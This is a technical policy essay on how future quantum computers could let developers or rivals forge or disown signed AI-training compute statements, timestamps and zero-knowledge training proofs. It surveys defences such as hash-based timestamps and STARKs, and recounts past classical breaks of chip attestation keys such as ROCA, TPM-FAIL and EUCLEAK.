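Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 and sends its regulator a signed statement that the run used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. In 2033, quantum computers become able to compute elliptic-curve private keys. In 2036, a former employee says the run used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The regulator accuses the developer of making a false statement. The developer answers that it never sent the statement and that someone must have forged it after 2033. The signature is genuine, but it can't settle the dispute. Cryptographers call disowning a signature in this way repudiation. Brown (2021) described how it could be done with old RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in *Non-repudiation threatened by future quantum attacks?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list.

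A rival could instead forge a second statement, also dated 2026, in which the developer admits to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer can backdate its own statements without a quantum computer, since it has the key and can enter any date. With a quantum computer, it could also forge other people's signatures, such as an auditor's on a letter confirming the lower figure.

Forging an old record is easier than faking a live attestation, where the attacker has to answer a fresh nonce while the regulator can still inspect the chip. To forge an old record, an attacker needs only a public key from an old certificate, and can spend months computing the private key without attacking any chip or server. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this "harvest now, forge later." Moving chips to post-quantum signatures in 2030 would protect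 later reports, but records from 2026 would still have their old signatures.

Revoking a compromised key also comes too late to protect the records. The regulator can reject everything signed with that key, which loses the genuine records along with the false ones, or it can accept records dated before the revocation, which lets a forger use an earlier date. The forgeries undermine the evidence used in audits, prosecutions and disputes between treaty members, but they don't affect how chips run.

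### Timestamps from a trusted authority

The usual defense is to prove that the signature existed before the break. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that if a document and its signature existed when only the legitimate signer could have produced them, they remain good evidence even after others learn to forge new ones.

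*Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams et al., 2001), also known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard method. Within minutes or hours of signing, the developer sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a token. A verifier later checks the token, then checks that the developer's certificate was valid and unrevoked on that date.

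Timestamps work well against ordinary key theft. According to *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping*, a thief who has a company's key can sign anything, but can't obtain a timestamp earlier than the company's own timestamped report that it has changed keys. This assumes that the timestamping authority can be trusted. If the authority uses RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer can compute its key too and put any date on a forged statement.

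Adams and colleagues warn that once an authority's key is compromised, nobody can trust any token signed with it. As safeguards, they suggest getting a second token from another authority or having the authority keep a record of every token it issues, so that a forged token would be missing from the record. The second token doesn't help against a quantum computer if both authorities use elliptic curves. People can still use the record to detect forgeries after the break, but only if the authority protected it beforehand, for example by giving outsiders its hash.

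### Renewing a timestamp before its algorithm fails

An archive can also protect an old timestamp by getting a new one that covers it. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) standardized this process as RFC 4998.

Suppose the developer's 2026 token uses RSA, and in 2031 the archive has it stamped again by an authority that uses hash-based signatures. In 2036, the 2031 token is still secure, so a verifier knows that the 2026 token existed by 2031. Nobody could forge RSA signatures in 2031, so the 2026 token is genuine, and the statement existed in 2026.

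If only the signature algorithm is about to fail, the archive can hash and restamp its old timestamps without opening the records. If the hash function is about to fail, the archive has to hash every record again, because someone who could find hash collisions could attach a different document to an old timestamp. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) overlooked this difference and proposed restamping only the old timestamp. Bayer and colleagues corrected the mistake a year later. An attacker who can break RSA but not SHA-256 can't swap documents this way, so restamping the old timestamps is enough.

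*On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, by Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, proves the method secure in a mathematical model of long-term archiving. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents software for both kinds of renewal.

Knowing when to renew tokens is difficult. A government that secretly built a capable quantum computer by 2030 could forge a token dated 2026 and have it renewed in 2031 along with the genuine ones. Gondrom and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn only afterward that an algorithm had become insecure. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records from different authorities, with different hash functions and signature algorithms. For AI compliance records, it would make sense for one of them to use hash-based signatures from the start.

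Each renewal may also add another authority that the verifier has to trust. *Assessing Trust in the Long-Term Protection of Documents* (Vigil, Cabarcas and colleagues, 2014) finds that trust fades over time as the number of these authorities grows. An archive that misses the deadline can still restamp its RSA tokens after the break, but the new stamp would show only that the tokens existed by then, when anyone with a quantum computer could have forged them.

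### Timestamps that depend on hashes

Haber and Stornetta wanted timestamps that even a dishonest authority could not backdate. In their main scheme, the service links its certificates in a hash chain and tells each client which client came next. To backdate a statement, the service would have to insert it into a chain whose later links other clients already hold, which would require finding a hash collision.

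The service also signs its certificates, but Haber and Stornetta point out that the links establish the time without the signatures. The links would therefore still work if a quantum computer broke the signatures. The remaining danger is that a service could fake an entire chain, long enough that anyone checking it would give up.

Printing a hash of the records in a newspaper prevents this forgery, as it does for usage logs. Bayer and colleagues proposed a daily advertisement with the top hash of a Merkle tree covering many requests. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a weekly summary hash printed in *The New York Times*.

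The developer has to submit its statement before the break and keep the hashes that connect the statement to the printed value. After the break, it doesn't need to do anything more as long as the hash function remains secure. If the hash function failed, all the earlier timestamps would be in doubt unless someone had renewed them before then.

### One signature for a whole archive

Regulators and developers will already have years of records with old signatures. Kao, whose company makes an audit platform for AI, compares re-signing every old record with signing only the top hash of a Merkle tree that contains them all.

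With hash-based signatures, signing every entry takes much longer than signing only the top hash. Kao reports about five signatures a second for one version of SLH-DSA on a single processor core. At that speed, signing each of the 4.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> entries in the five-year log described earlier would take about 280 years. Signing only the top hash would take about a fifth of a second and add 7,856 bytes, although the archive would still have to hash every entry.

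Kao proves that anyone who forges a record with a post-quantum signature must either break the signature scheme or find a hash collision. But the proof assumes the attacker doesn't have the signing key, which a dishonest developer would have. In 2036, the developer could alter its archive, sign the new top hash and claim it signed that hash in 2029. CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* points out that even an honest new signature doesn't show who originally signed a document or when.

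An outsider therefore has to establish the date. Whoever keeps the archive could get a timestamp from an authority that uses hash-based signatures, or could publish a hash of the archive. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the regulator gathers all the signed statements it has received, along with the certificates and revocation lists needed to check them. It builds a Merkle tree from these records and prints the top hash in a newspaper. The printed hash is the same length whether the archive holds ten records or 44 billion.

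In 2036, the regulator produces the developer's statement and its inclusion proof. The court computes the top hash from them and compares it with the one printed in a library's copy of the newspaper. If they match, the statement and its signature existed in 2026, when no quantum computer could forge the signature. The developer can then no longer blame a quantum computer, though it can still claim that someone stole its key. The rival's forged confession fails the same test because it isn't in the tree.

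The archive, like a usage log, can preserve a false statement, so the printed hash does not show whether the run used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Haber and Stornetta claim only that a timestamp is evidence against backdating. A developer that publishes a hash of its own archive can also cheat by putting both figures in the archive and later producing whichever suits it, since the hash does not reveal the contents. The regulator can prevent this by collecting the statement in 2026.

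Routine records may be harder to falsify than compute totals. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that timestamps all its documents each day, before anyone knows which will be incriminating. By the time the company finds out, it is too late to change them. A developer knows from the start that its compute total matters, but it may not know which job schedules and maintenance notes will later contradict that total.

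If the regulator first hashes its archive in 2036, it can prevent further changes, but it can't tell which records are already forgeries. It would have to look for hashes that other people saved before the break.

### How long the law requires records to be kept

The main retention rules for AI records set time limits without requiring anyone to renew signatures. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the EU representative of a foreign developer must keep a general-purpose model's technical documentation, including details of the computing resources used in training, for ten years after the model goes on the market. Article 18 sets the same period for documentation of high-risk AI systems, but Article 19 requires providers to keep those systems' automatic logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer.

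California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. US export regulations also generally require companies to keep export records for five years.

The ten-year rules are the most exposed to a quantum computer. A representative would have to keep documents for a model released in 2026 until 2036, and CENSUS reports that NIST has proposed disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. Under the six-month minimum, a provider could lawfully delete its logs long before a dispute began, leaving nothing to authenticate.

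According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a US executive order from June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and extends post-quantum requirements to contractors. Agencies would still need to protect anything they had signed with older algorithms. According to CENSUS, preserving signed documents is already a regulated service in the EU, but the AI Act does not require developers to use it.

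### When a court has to decide

If nobody timestamped a statement before the break, its signature can no longer prove who signed it, and a court has to rely on other evidence. For this reason, Hansen (2026) calls backdated forgery "not a serious threat" in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, an email to a software mailing list. The victim of a forged contract could tell the court that anyone can now forge the signature, and ask it to let experts search the other side's computers.

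This argument works well against a forged contract that left no other trace, but the developer could also use it to disown its genuine statement. The regulator would then need emails, witnesses or invoices to show that the developer had sent the statement. Bills might also help show how much computation the developer actually used. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 21 million chip-hours, compared with fewer than 6 million for the run the developer declared.

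Brown also thinks the practical risk is limited. Signers can already claim that someone stole their keys, and he expects courts and other social institutions to do more than digital signatures to hold people to their word. That expectation is reasonable within one country, but in a treaty dispute, a government could refuse to let foreign experts search its computers, and the treaty's members might not accept any court's authority to order a search.

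Treaty members could agree in advance on when a government may disown a signature. Adams and colleagues note that a policy for verifying signatures can set a deadline for reporting a compromised key. A treaty could give each government a year to challenge any record signed in its name, then treat unchallenged records as genuine. Each government would need to receive copies of those records while it could still detect a forgery.

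## Which cryptographic proofs about AI training could be forged

A timestamp can show that a developer made a statement in 2026, but not that the statement was true. Proofs of training are meant to show that a developer's statements about training are true. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a proof that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either. A developer commits to a model or dataset by publishing a short value, such as a hash, that fixes it without disclosing it.

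A developer might publish a hash of its training data and later a hash of the finished weights. The proof would show that the declared procedure, applied to that data, produces exactly those weights. If the procedure specifies the number and size of the training steps, the proof would also show how much computation the run needed.

A regulator might prefer a zero-knowledge proof of training to attestation because the proof does not depend on a secret inside the developer's hardware. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that an international agreement should not rest on chips that only a handful of companies make, and they estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach data centers. Anyone can check a proof with public software, and the developer does not have to hand its weights to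 a trusted cluster, as Shavit's design would require. But the proof covers only the run that the developer declares, so it can't reveal an undeclared run elsewhere.

### From a computation to a polynomial

Most proof systems encode the numbers in a computation as values of polynomials, and the rules of the computation as equations between those polynomials. The verifier picks a random point and checks the equations there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at most at *d* points. If the degree is a billion and the verifier chooses among 2<sup>254</sup> points, a false equation has less than one chance in 10<sup>67</sup> of passing.

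The check works only if the prover fixed the polynomials before learning the point. A polynomial commitment enforces this order. This short value fixes a polynomial and lets the prover show later what it equals at any point. Whether a quantum computer can forge a proof depends mainly on the mathematics behind this commitment.

### A setup with a secret number

Many SNARKs use the KZG commitment (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010). *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses it to prove that an AI model produced a particular output.

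Before anyone can make a proof, the organizers of a "trusted setup" choose a secret number *s*, say 10. They publish the elliptic-curve points *G*, 10*G* and 100*G*, which hide the powers of *s*, and then destroy *s*. A real *s* has about 77 digits, and an ordinary computer can't recover it from the points.

To commit to the polynomial *X*<sup>2</sup> + 4*X*, the prover adds 100*G* to four times 10*G*. The result, 140*G*, hides the polynomial's value at the secret point, although the prover never learns that the point is 10. The verifier then asks for the value at *X* = 2. The prover answers 12 and supports the answer with a division:

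(*X*<sup>2</sup> + 4*X* − 12) / (*X* − 2) = *X* + 6

The division leaves no remainder because 12 is the right answer. The prover evaluates *X* + 6 at the secret point by adding 10*G* and 6*G*, and sends the sum, 16*G*, as the proof. The verifier must then confirm that 16 × (10 − 2) = 140 − 12 without seeing the secret. A pairing, a function of two curve points, lets the verifier check one multiplication of hidden numbers.

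If a cheat claims that the value is 20, the division leaves a remainder, so the cheat can't use it to make a proof. The check would accept 15, which is (140 − 20) / (10 − 2), but the cheat can't calculate this without knowing *s*. An attacker with a quantum computer can run Shor's algorithm on *G* and 10*G*, learn that *s* is 10, and send 15*G*. The false claim then passes the check because 15 × 8 = 140 − 20.

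The attacker can do everything else on an ordinary computer. They can support any value at any point and so make all the equations balance for a training run that never happened. Anyone who gets a copy of the 77-digit number can do the same for as long as verifiers accept the setup. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call these attacks "on-setup" in a Google study, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*.

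Setup organizers usually have many participants contribute to *s*, and Chen and colleagues explain that nobody can recover it as long as one participant is honest. Like splitting a license-signing key into shares, this protects against theft but not against a quantum computer. A second setup would publish new points, and the attacker would need one more quantum computation to break it.

### Why old proofs can stay private

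A commitment has to be binding, so that the prover can't change the committed value, and hiding, so that nobody else can learn it. *Artemis* (2024), a paper on proofs for machine learning, defines the two properties separately. A quantum computer can break one without breaking the other.

Pedersen commitments, which also use elliptic curves, show how a forgery could work. To commit to the value 12, the prover picks a random number, say 3, and publishes 12*G* + 3*H*, where *G* and *H* are public points. If *H* equals 5*G*, though nobody knows it, the commitment equals 27*G*.

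Someone with a quantum computer can learn the 5 and the 27, but not the committed value. It could be 12 with the random number 3, 7 with the random number 4, or 2 with the random number 5, which all give 27. In the remainder arithmetic that real systems use, every possible value has a matching random number, so no computer can tell which value was committed. But a prover who has learned the 5 can commit to 12 and later claim to have committed to 2.

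A developer that published a proof in 2027 would therefore not have to fear that a quantum computer could extract its weights in 2036, provided the system masked every value in this way and its privacy guarantee covered quantum attackers. The theorem in *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving deep-learning training, covers only efficient algorithms on ordinary computers, so it leaves open whether a quantum computer could extract the weights.

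The privacy argument for KZG-based systems relies on the secret *s* being enough to forge proofs. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical simulator that uses *s* to make valid proofs without seeing the model's weights. If these forgeries are indistinguishable from real proofs, the real proofs can't reveal the weights. For the same reason, a regulator could not recognize a forgery by examining it. An old proof would still count as evidence if it had a hash-based timestamp from before the break, as an old signature would.

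### Elliptic curves without a trusted setup

Some proof systems avoid a trusted setup by using Pedersen commitments. A public procedure, such as hashing a known phrase, produces the points *G* and *H*, so no organizer knows the number that *G* is multiplied by to get *H*. This removes the risk of a dishonest organizer, but a quantum computer can still compute the number from the points. One computation is again enough for unlimited forgeries for as long as the system keeps the same points.

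In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind that proves how well a committed model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

Their soundness theorem limits a cheat's chance of success to the sum of several terms. The terms from random checking total less than 2<sup>−209</sup> for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and no computer can increase them. The others, about 2<sup>−128</sup> each, depend on nobody being able to find the hidden number connecting two curve points. The theorem guarantees nothing against an attacker who can find that number, for example with a quantum computer, because their chance of success is close to 1.

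### Replacing the curve with hashes

In a STARK, the prover commits to a polynomial by computing its value at many points and hashing the values into a Merkle tree. The verifier can then ask to see any of the values. But the tree can hold any list of values, and a prover who could choose them all freely could satisfy any equation. The verifier therefore needs a test that the values fit a polynomial of the permitted degree.

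STARKs use a test called FRI, which repeatedly halves the polynomial. Take 3 + 5*X* + 2*X*<sup>2</sup> + 4*X*<sup>3</sup>. The even powers give 3 + 2*Y* and the odd powers give 5 + 4*Y*, where *Y* stands for *X*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier sends a random number, say 2, and the prover combines the halves:

(3 + 2*Y*) + 2 × (5 + 4*Y*) = 13 + 10*Y*

The prover hashes the values of this shorter polynomial into a second Merkle tree. For a spot check, the verifier opens the original polynomial at 1 and −1 and gets 14 and −4. Half their sum, 5, is the even part at *Y* = 1, and half their difference, 9, is the odd part. The shorter polynomial should therefore equal 5 + 2 × 9 = 23 at *Y* = 1, and it does, since 13 + 10 = 23.

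Another round, with the random number 3, reduces 13 + 10*Y* to the constant 43. A polynomial with a billion coefficients needs about 30 rounds. If the original values do not fit a permitted polynomial, the prover can reach a constant only by cheating at many positions, and random spot checks are likely to catch at least one.

*Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes a design for moving cryptocurrency accounts to safer keys. The design uses 29 spot checks. A cheat with a 1 in 16 chance of passing each check would have about a 1 in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of passing all 29. The design also masks the polynomials, so the opened values are within a statistical distance of 2<sup>−122</sup> of values that anyone could simulate without the secret.

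Shor's algorithm does not break STARKs, but a quantum computer would make forging one slightly easier. In practice, the prover gets its random numbers by hashing its own commitments instead of receiving them from a verifier, so a dishonest prover can keep changing the commitments until the numbers let a false proof pass. Grover's algorithm speeds up this search.

Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that this speedup is limited, assuming the hash function behaves like a random one. If a cheat has a chance ε of getting lucky in any one round and the hash has λ bits, a quantum attacker who computes *t* hashes succeeds with a probability of at most roughly

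*t*<sup>2</sup>ε + *t*<sup>3</sup>/2<sup>λ</sup>

The first term comes from Grover's search and the second from hash collisions. With a 256-bit hash, the second term matters only after about 2<sup>85</sup> hashes, as in the collision attack on usage logs. The first term can matter much sooner. If ε is 2<sup>−100</sup>, a cheater needs about 2<sup>100</sup> attempts with an ordinary computer but only about 2<sup>50</sup> with a quantum computer. At a million hashes a second, the quantum attack would take about 36 years. Designers can restore the security margin with more spot checks and a larger range of random numbers.

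The theorem helps only if designers know ε. Some systems save time by relying on conjectures and making fewer spot checks than the proofs about FRI require. Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved several of those conjectures in 2025. A regulator should therefore ask for as many spot checks as the proofs require.

### Systems built so far

The first practical proofs of training covered only very simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a proof of training for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The proof took about an hour of preparation and ten minutes of proving.

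Abbaszadeh and colleagues scaled their system, Kaizen, to an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen makes a proof after every training step. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each proof shows both that the latest step was correct and that a valid proof existed for the step before. The proof therefore stays the same size however long the training lasts. But an attacker who could forge Kaizen's proofs would need to forge only the last one.

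Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each training step for a model with about 10 million parameters, so proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. A frontier model with 405 billion parameters is about 40,000 times larger.

Several faster systems prove less. An inference proof shows that a committed model produced a given output. It could stop a company from showing inspectors one model and serving customers another, but it does not show how the company trained either. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zkLLM takes roughly 15 minutes to prove an output from a 13-billion-parameter language model with an input of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves one step of fine-tuning (making small adjustments to a finished model).

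| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Commitment | Forgeable with a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | One model output | 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes | KZG | Yes |
| zkLLM | One model output | 13 billion | 15 minutes | Pedersen | Yes |
| zkDL | Training computation | 10 million | Tens of seconds | Pedersen | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds, main operations only | Pedersen | Yes |
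| Kaizen | A training run | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | "Aggregatable," type not named | Unclear |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Not named | Unclear |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A sampled training step | 405 billion, estimate only | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Hashes | No, if left unwrapped |

The zkDL figure comes from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ. Chen and colleagues used a server without AI chips and proved the output for a single input token. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so their 131 seconds is not the time for a complete proof.

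Another system, *NanoZK* (2026), proves a language model's output one layer at a time. Its proofs for parts of a layer are only 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes each. FRI proofs are usually much larger, so NanoZK probably relies on elliptic curves and would fail too.

Elliptic curves can make proofs very small. A proof in Groth16, a widely used pairing-based SNARK, is about 256 bytes, compared with about 200 kilobytes for the STARK that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. Much of that advantage is lost with large AI models. ZKTorch's proof for a 7-billion-parameter model is 23 megabytes and takes 100 seconds to check. Liang and colleagues' proofs for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters are about 20 megabytes and take under half a second to check. Kaizen's are 1.63 megabytes and take 0.13 seconds. An inspector could easily store or send 200 kilobytes, so proof size is a weak reason to prefer elliptic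 curves.

### Moving existing systems to hashes

A hash-based replacement is possible in principle, and some systems would need less rebuilding than others. zkDL and Liang and colleagues' system use sumcheck, which reduces a large calculation to a few questions about committed polynomials. Sumcheck relies on random challenges, not elliptic curves, so designers could keep it and replace the commitment scheme. Polyhedra's *Expander & ECC Prover Update*, a company post about a similar proof system, describes an interface that accepts different commitment schemes, although the two it names, KZG and Hyrax, both use elliptic curves.

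ZKTorch would be harder to convert. Chen and colleagues fold many small proofs into a few, which works because KZG commitments can be added together. A hash-based version would need a different way to combine proofs, since hashes lack this property.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their scheme on hashes instead. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of its data, starting weights and a description of the model. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer repeats it from stored weights. A STARK then shows that randomly chosen results match both the earlier hashes and the declared calculation, without revealing the model.

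Checking every multiplication would take far too much computation, so the auditor samples 4,605 results from each large matrix. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If only one result in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor will miss them all 63% of the time. The developer chooses where to cheat, so the auditor would need larger samples wherever a small change could matter.

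The estimated cost of these proofs is low. Proving one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $14,000, and proving a single operation about $12. Mixing large and small checks over a $100 million training run would cost about $326,000. The developer would also lose 2% to 10% of its training budget, mostly because the chips would have to perform every calculation in the same order each time.

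Nobody has tested the whole design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They say nobody has yet proved a language model's full training step in the number format that AI chips use. Existing systems first convert the numbers to a simpler format, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Their estimates also assume a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not measured for this task.

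Although the design's proofs use hashes, the choice of hash function still needs care. The developer's chips would use Poseidon because proving a Poseidon hash takes about a hundredth as much computation as proving a SHA-256 hash. Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for much less time, so its resistance to attack is less certain.

The developer could also invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the design compares them with hashes of the data passing between machines. Either the auditor installs a physical tap on the network cables, or a network card reports the traffic and proves its identity with a key. If that key uses RSA or an elliptic curve, an attacker who broke it could forge the card's reports, and the STARK would confirm a match with false traffic. The researchers prefer the physical tap against determined adversaries.

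### Hash-based proofs inside a pairing-based wrapper

Some STARK systems end with a compression step. The prover makes a STARK, then a Groth16 proof that it has checked a valid STARK. The verifier receives only the small Groth16 proof. Cryptocurrency systems do this because storing and checking data on a blockchain is expensive.

A forger can skip the STARK altogether. In Groth16, the prover sends three curve points that hide numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, and the verifier checks that

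*AB* = αβ + *L*γ + *C*δ

The verifier calculates *L*, also in hidden form, from the prover's claim. The other four numbers are secrets from a trusted setup, published only as curve points. A forger who has computed γ and δ can use the published points for α and β as *A* and *B*, and set *C* = −*L*γ/δ. The last two terms then cancel, so the check passes for any claim. Groth16 normally needs a separate setup for each program, but a wrapper always runs the same STARK-checking program, so two quantum computations would be enough to forge any proof that uses the wrapper.

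Babbush and colleagues at Google wanted to show, without publishing the circuits, that they had found quantum circuits that need fewer resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography, so they released a proof made with SP1, which is hash-based, and Groth16. A machine powerful enough to run the circuits could also compute Groth16's secrets and forge such a proof. This does not weaken Google's claim, since nobody had such a machine in 2026, but a regulator may need to check a training proof ten years after receiving it, when such a machine might exist.

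Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name RISC Zero as a suitable proof system, and RISC Zero also offers a Groth16 wrapper. Their figure of 200 kilobytes is consistent with an unwrapped STARK. A regulator could require developers to submit the unwrapped STARK and could then check it directly. If a developer kept only the 256-byte wrapper, the regulator could not recover the STARK from it.

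## Attestation keys already broken by classical attacks

Researchers have forged several kinds of chip signatures with ordinary equipment, though nobody has yet done so with a quantum computer. They exploited faults in particular products and did not break the mathematics of RSA or elliptic curves. These cases are still the closest thing to an observed break of public-key cryptography, because a verifier can't tell the forgeries from a quantum attacker's.

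### Weak RSA keys from Infineon chips

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described ROCA, a flaw in a code library from the chipmaker Infineon. An RSA key is the product of two secret primes, which a device should pick at random. Infineon's library built them from a formula to save time, which cut the number of possible values for each prime in a 512-bit key from about 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>99</sup>. An attacker who knew the formula could compute the private key from the public key without touching the device.

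On rented servers, breaking a 1024-bit key would cost at most $76 and breaking a 2048-bit key at most $40,305. The average cost would be half as much. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 17 days on 1,000 rented machines. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) later reported that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought graphics cards might lower the average cost for a 2048-bit key to about $2,000.

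Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) later gave a figure of at least 1 billion chips.

Some of the affected chips were Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that attest to the software a computer has loaded. Nemec and colleagues checked 41 laptop models and found that 10 had TPMs that produced weak keys. The manufacturer permanently embeds an endorsement key in every TPM, and this key does the same job as the H100's identity key. An attacker who computed the endorsement key could create a new key in ordinary software, certify it, and have a company's network accept it as the TPM's own. An attacker who computed a TPM's attestation key could start malicious software and report that nothing had changed.

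The older TPM standard, version 1.2, supports only 2048-bit RSA, so those chips could not switch to another algorithm. Nemec and colleagues expected that organizations would have to replace whole laptops. However, their web page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had released updates and guidance. An update can stop a TPM from generating more weak keys, but it can't replace a weak endorsement key that the manufacturer permanently embedded.

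### Seven months to repair Estonia's identity cards

Estonia's identity cards used the same Infineon chips. Cardholders use the cards to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services and to sign documents with legal force.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017, but Estonia learned of it only on August 30, from the researchers, according to Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*. A representative of the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, said he had notified Estonia in June, but government agencies told the newspaper Postimees that his information had been very vague. The Estonian Information System Authority concluded that both the vendors and the international warning systems had failed. It thought the warning systems were better suited to incidents that had already done damage than to newly found weaknesses.

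Revoking all the cards at once would have disrupted health records, tax services and the government's document exchange. Replacing them would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair. Engineers instead wrote a software update that moved the existing cards from RSA to elliptic-curve keys on P-384.

Cardholders began installing the update on October 25, eight weeks after the warning. On November 3, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, so their owners had to update before using them online again. By November 6, 120,000 people had updated, according to the authority's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017). By late March the total was 471,000, of whom 339,000 had updated from their own computers and 132,000 at police service points (*ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*,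 2018). The final count was 494,000, or 95% of the cards in electronic use (*The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018). At the start of April, the government permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others.

Estonia had unusual advantages. Its cards already contained elliptic-curve software and could be updated over the internet. Most applications could already accept the new signatures because the country's phone-based identity service had moved to elliptic curves years earlier. Spain had to deactivate the certificates on identity cards made since April 2015. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* repeats a newspaper's estimate that this could affect more than 17 million cards.

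Documents that Estonians had already signed remained valid. Cybernetica explains that legally binding signatures in Estonia always carry a timestamp, which can show that someone signed before the weakness became public. Old AI compliance records would need hash-based timestamps for the same reason.

The rest of the repair would not work for AI chips. An Estonian card could generate a new key, but the H100's identity key is in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Estonia also moved to the elliptic curve that Nvidia uses, so a quantum computer that could forge H100 reports could also forge the repaired cards' signatures.

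A second Estonian flaw shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what a manufacturer does with keys. The cards' keys were supposed to be generated inside the chip and never leave it. The researcher Paršovs suspected that some were generated elsewhere, and Postimees reports that confirming this took nearly 18 months. Gemalto had set up the police's machines to generate keys outside the chip, and 74,581 cards had keys made that way. Nvidia's assurance that it destroys its copies of identity keys is similarly hard for outsiders to check.

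### Keys that leaked while signing

The ECDSA formula given earlier for usage licenses shows why signing is a delicate operation. The signer computes *s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*, where *d* is the private key and *k* is a fresh random number. The values *r*, *s* and *z* are public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*) / *r*

A chip therefore has to hide *k* as carefully as the private key.

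In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi and colleagues found that the time TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics took to sign varied slightly with the secret number, so timing each signature revealed a little about it. About 1,300 signatures from Intel's TPM were enough to recover a 256-bit private key in less than two minutes. The Hacker News (2019) reports 4 to 20 minutes for an attack on a real computer, depending on how much access the attacker has. Recovering a key from the STMicroelectronics chip took up to 40,000 signatures.

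The researchers also ran the attack remotely over a fast network and recovered a VPN server's key in five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a security evaluation (Common Criteria level EAL 4+) meant to cover timing attacks.

Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) reported that both companies issued fixes, and the researchers confirmed that STMicroelectronics' new firmware resisted the attack. New firmware stops further leaks, but a key already copied still works until its owner replaces it.

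In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that exploited a similar leak in another Infineon library. Roche measured the electromagnetic signals from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, and recovered its ECDSA key. He needed physical access to the device and about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Yubico, the manufacturer, had already moved newer models to its own library, but owners of older ones can't update the firmware and have to replace the device.

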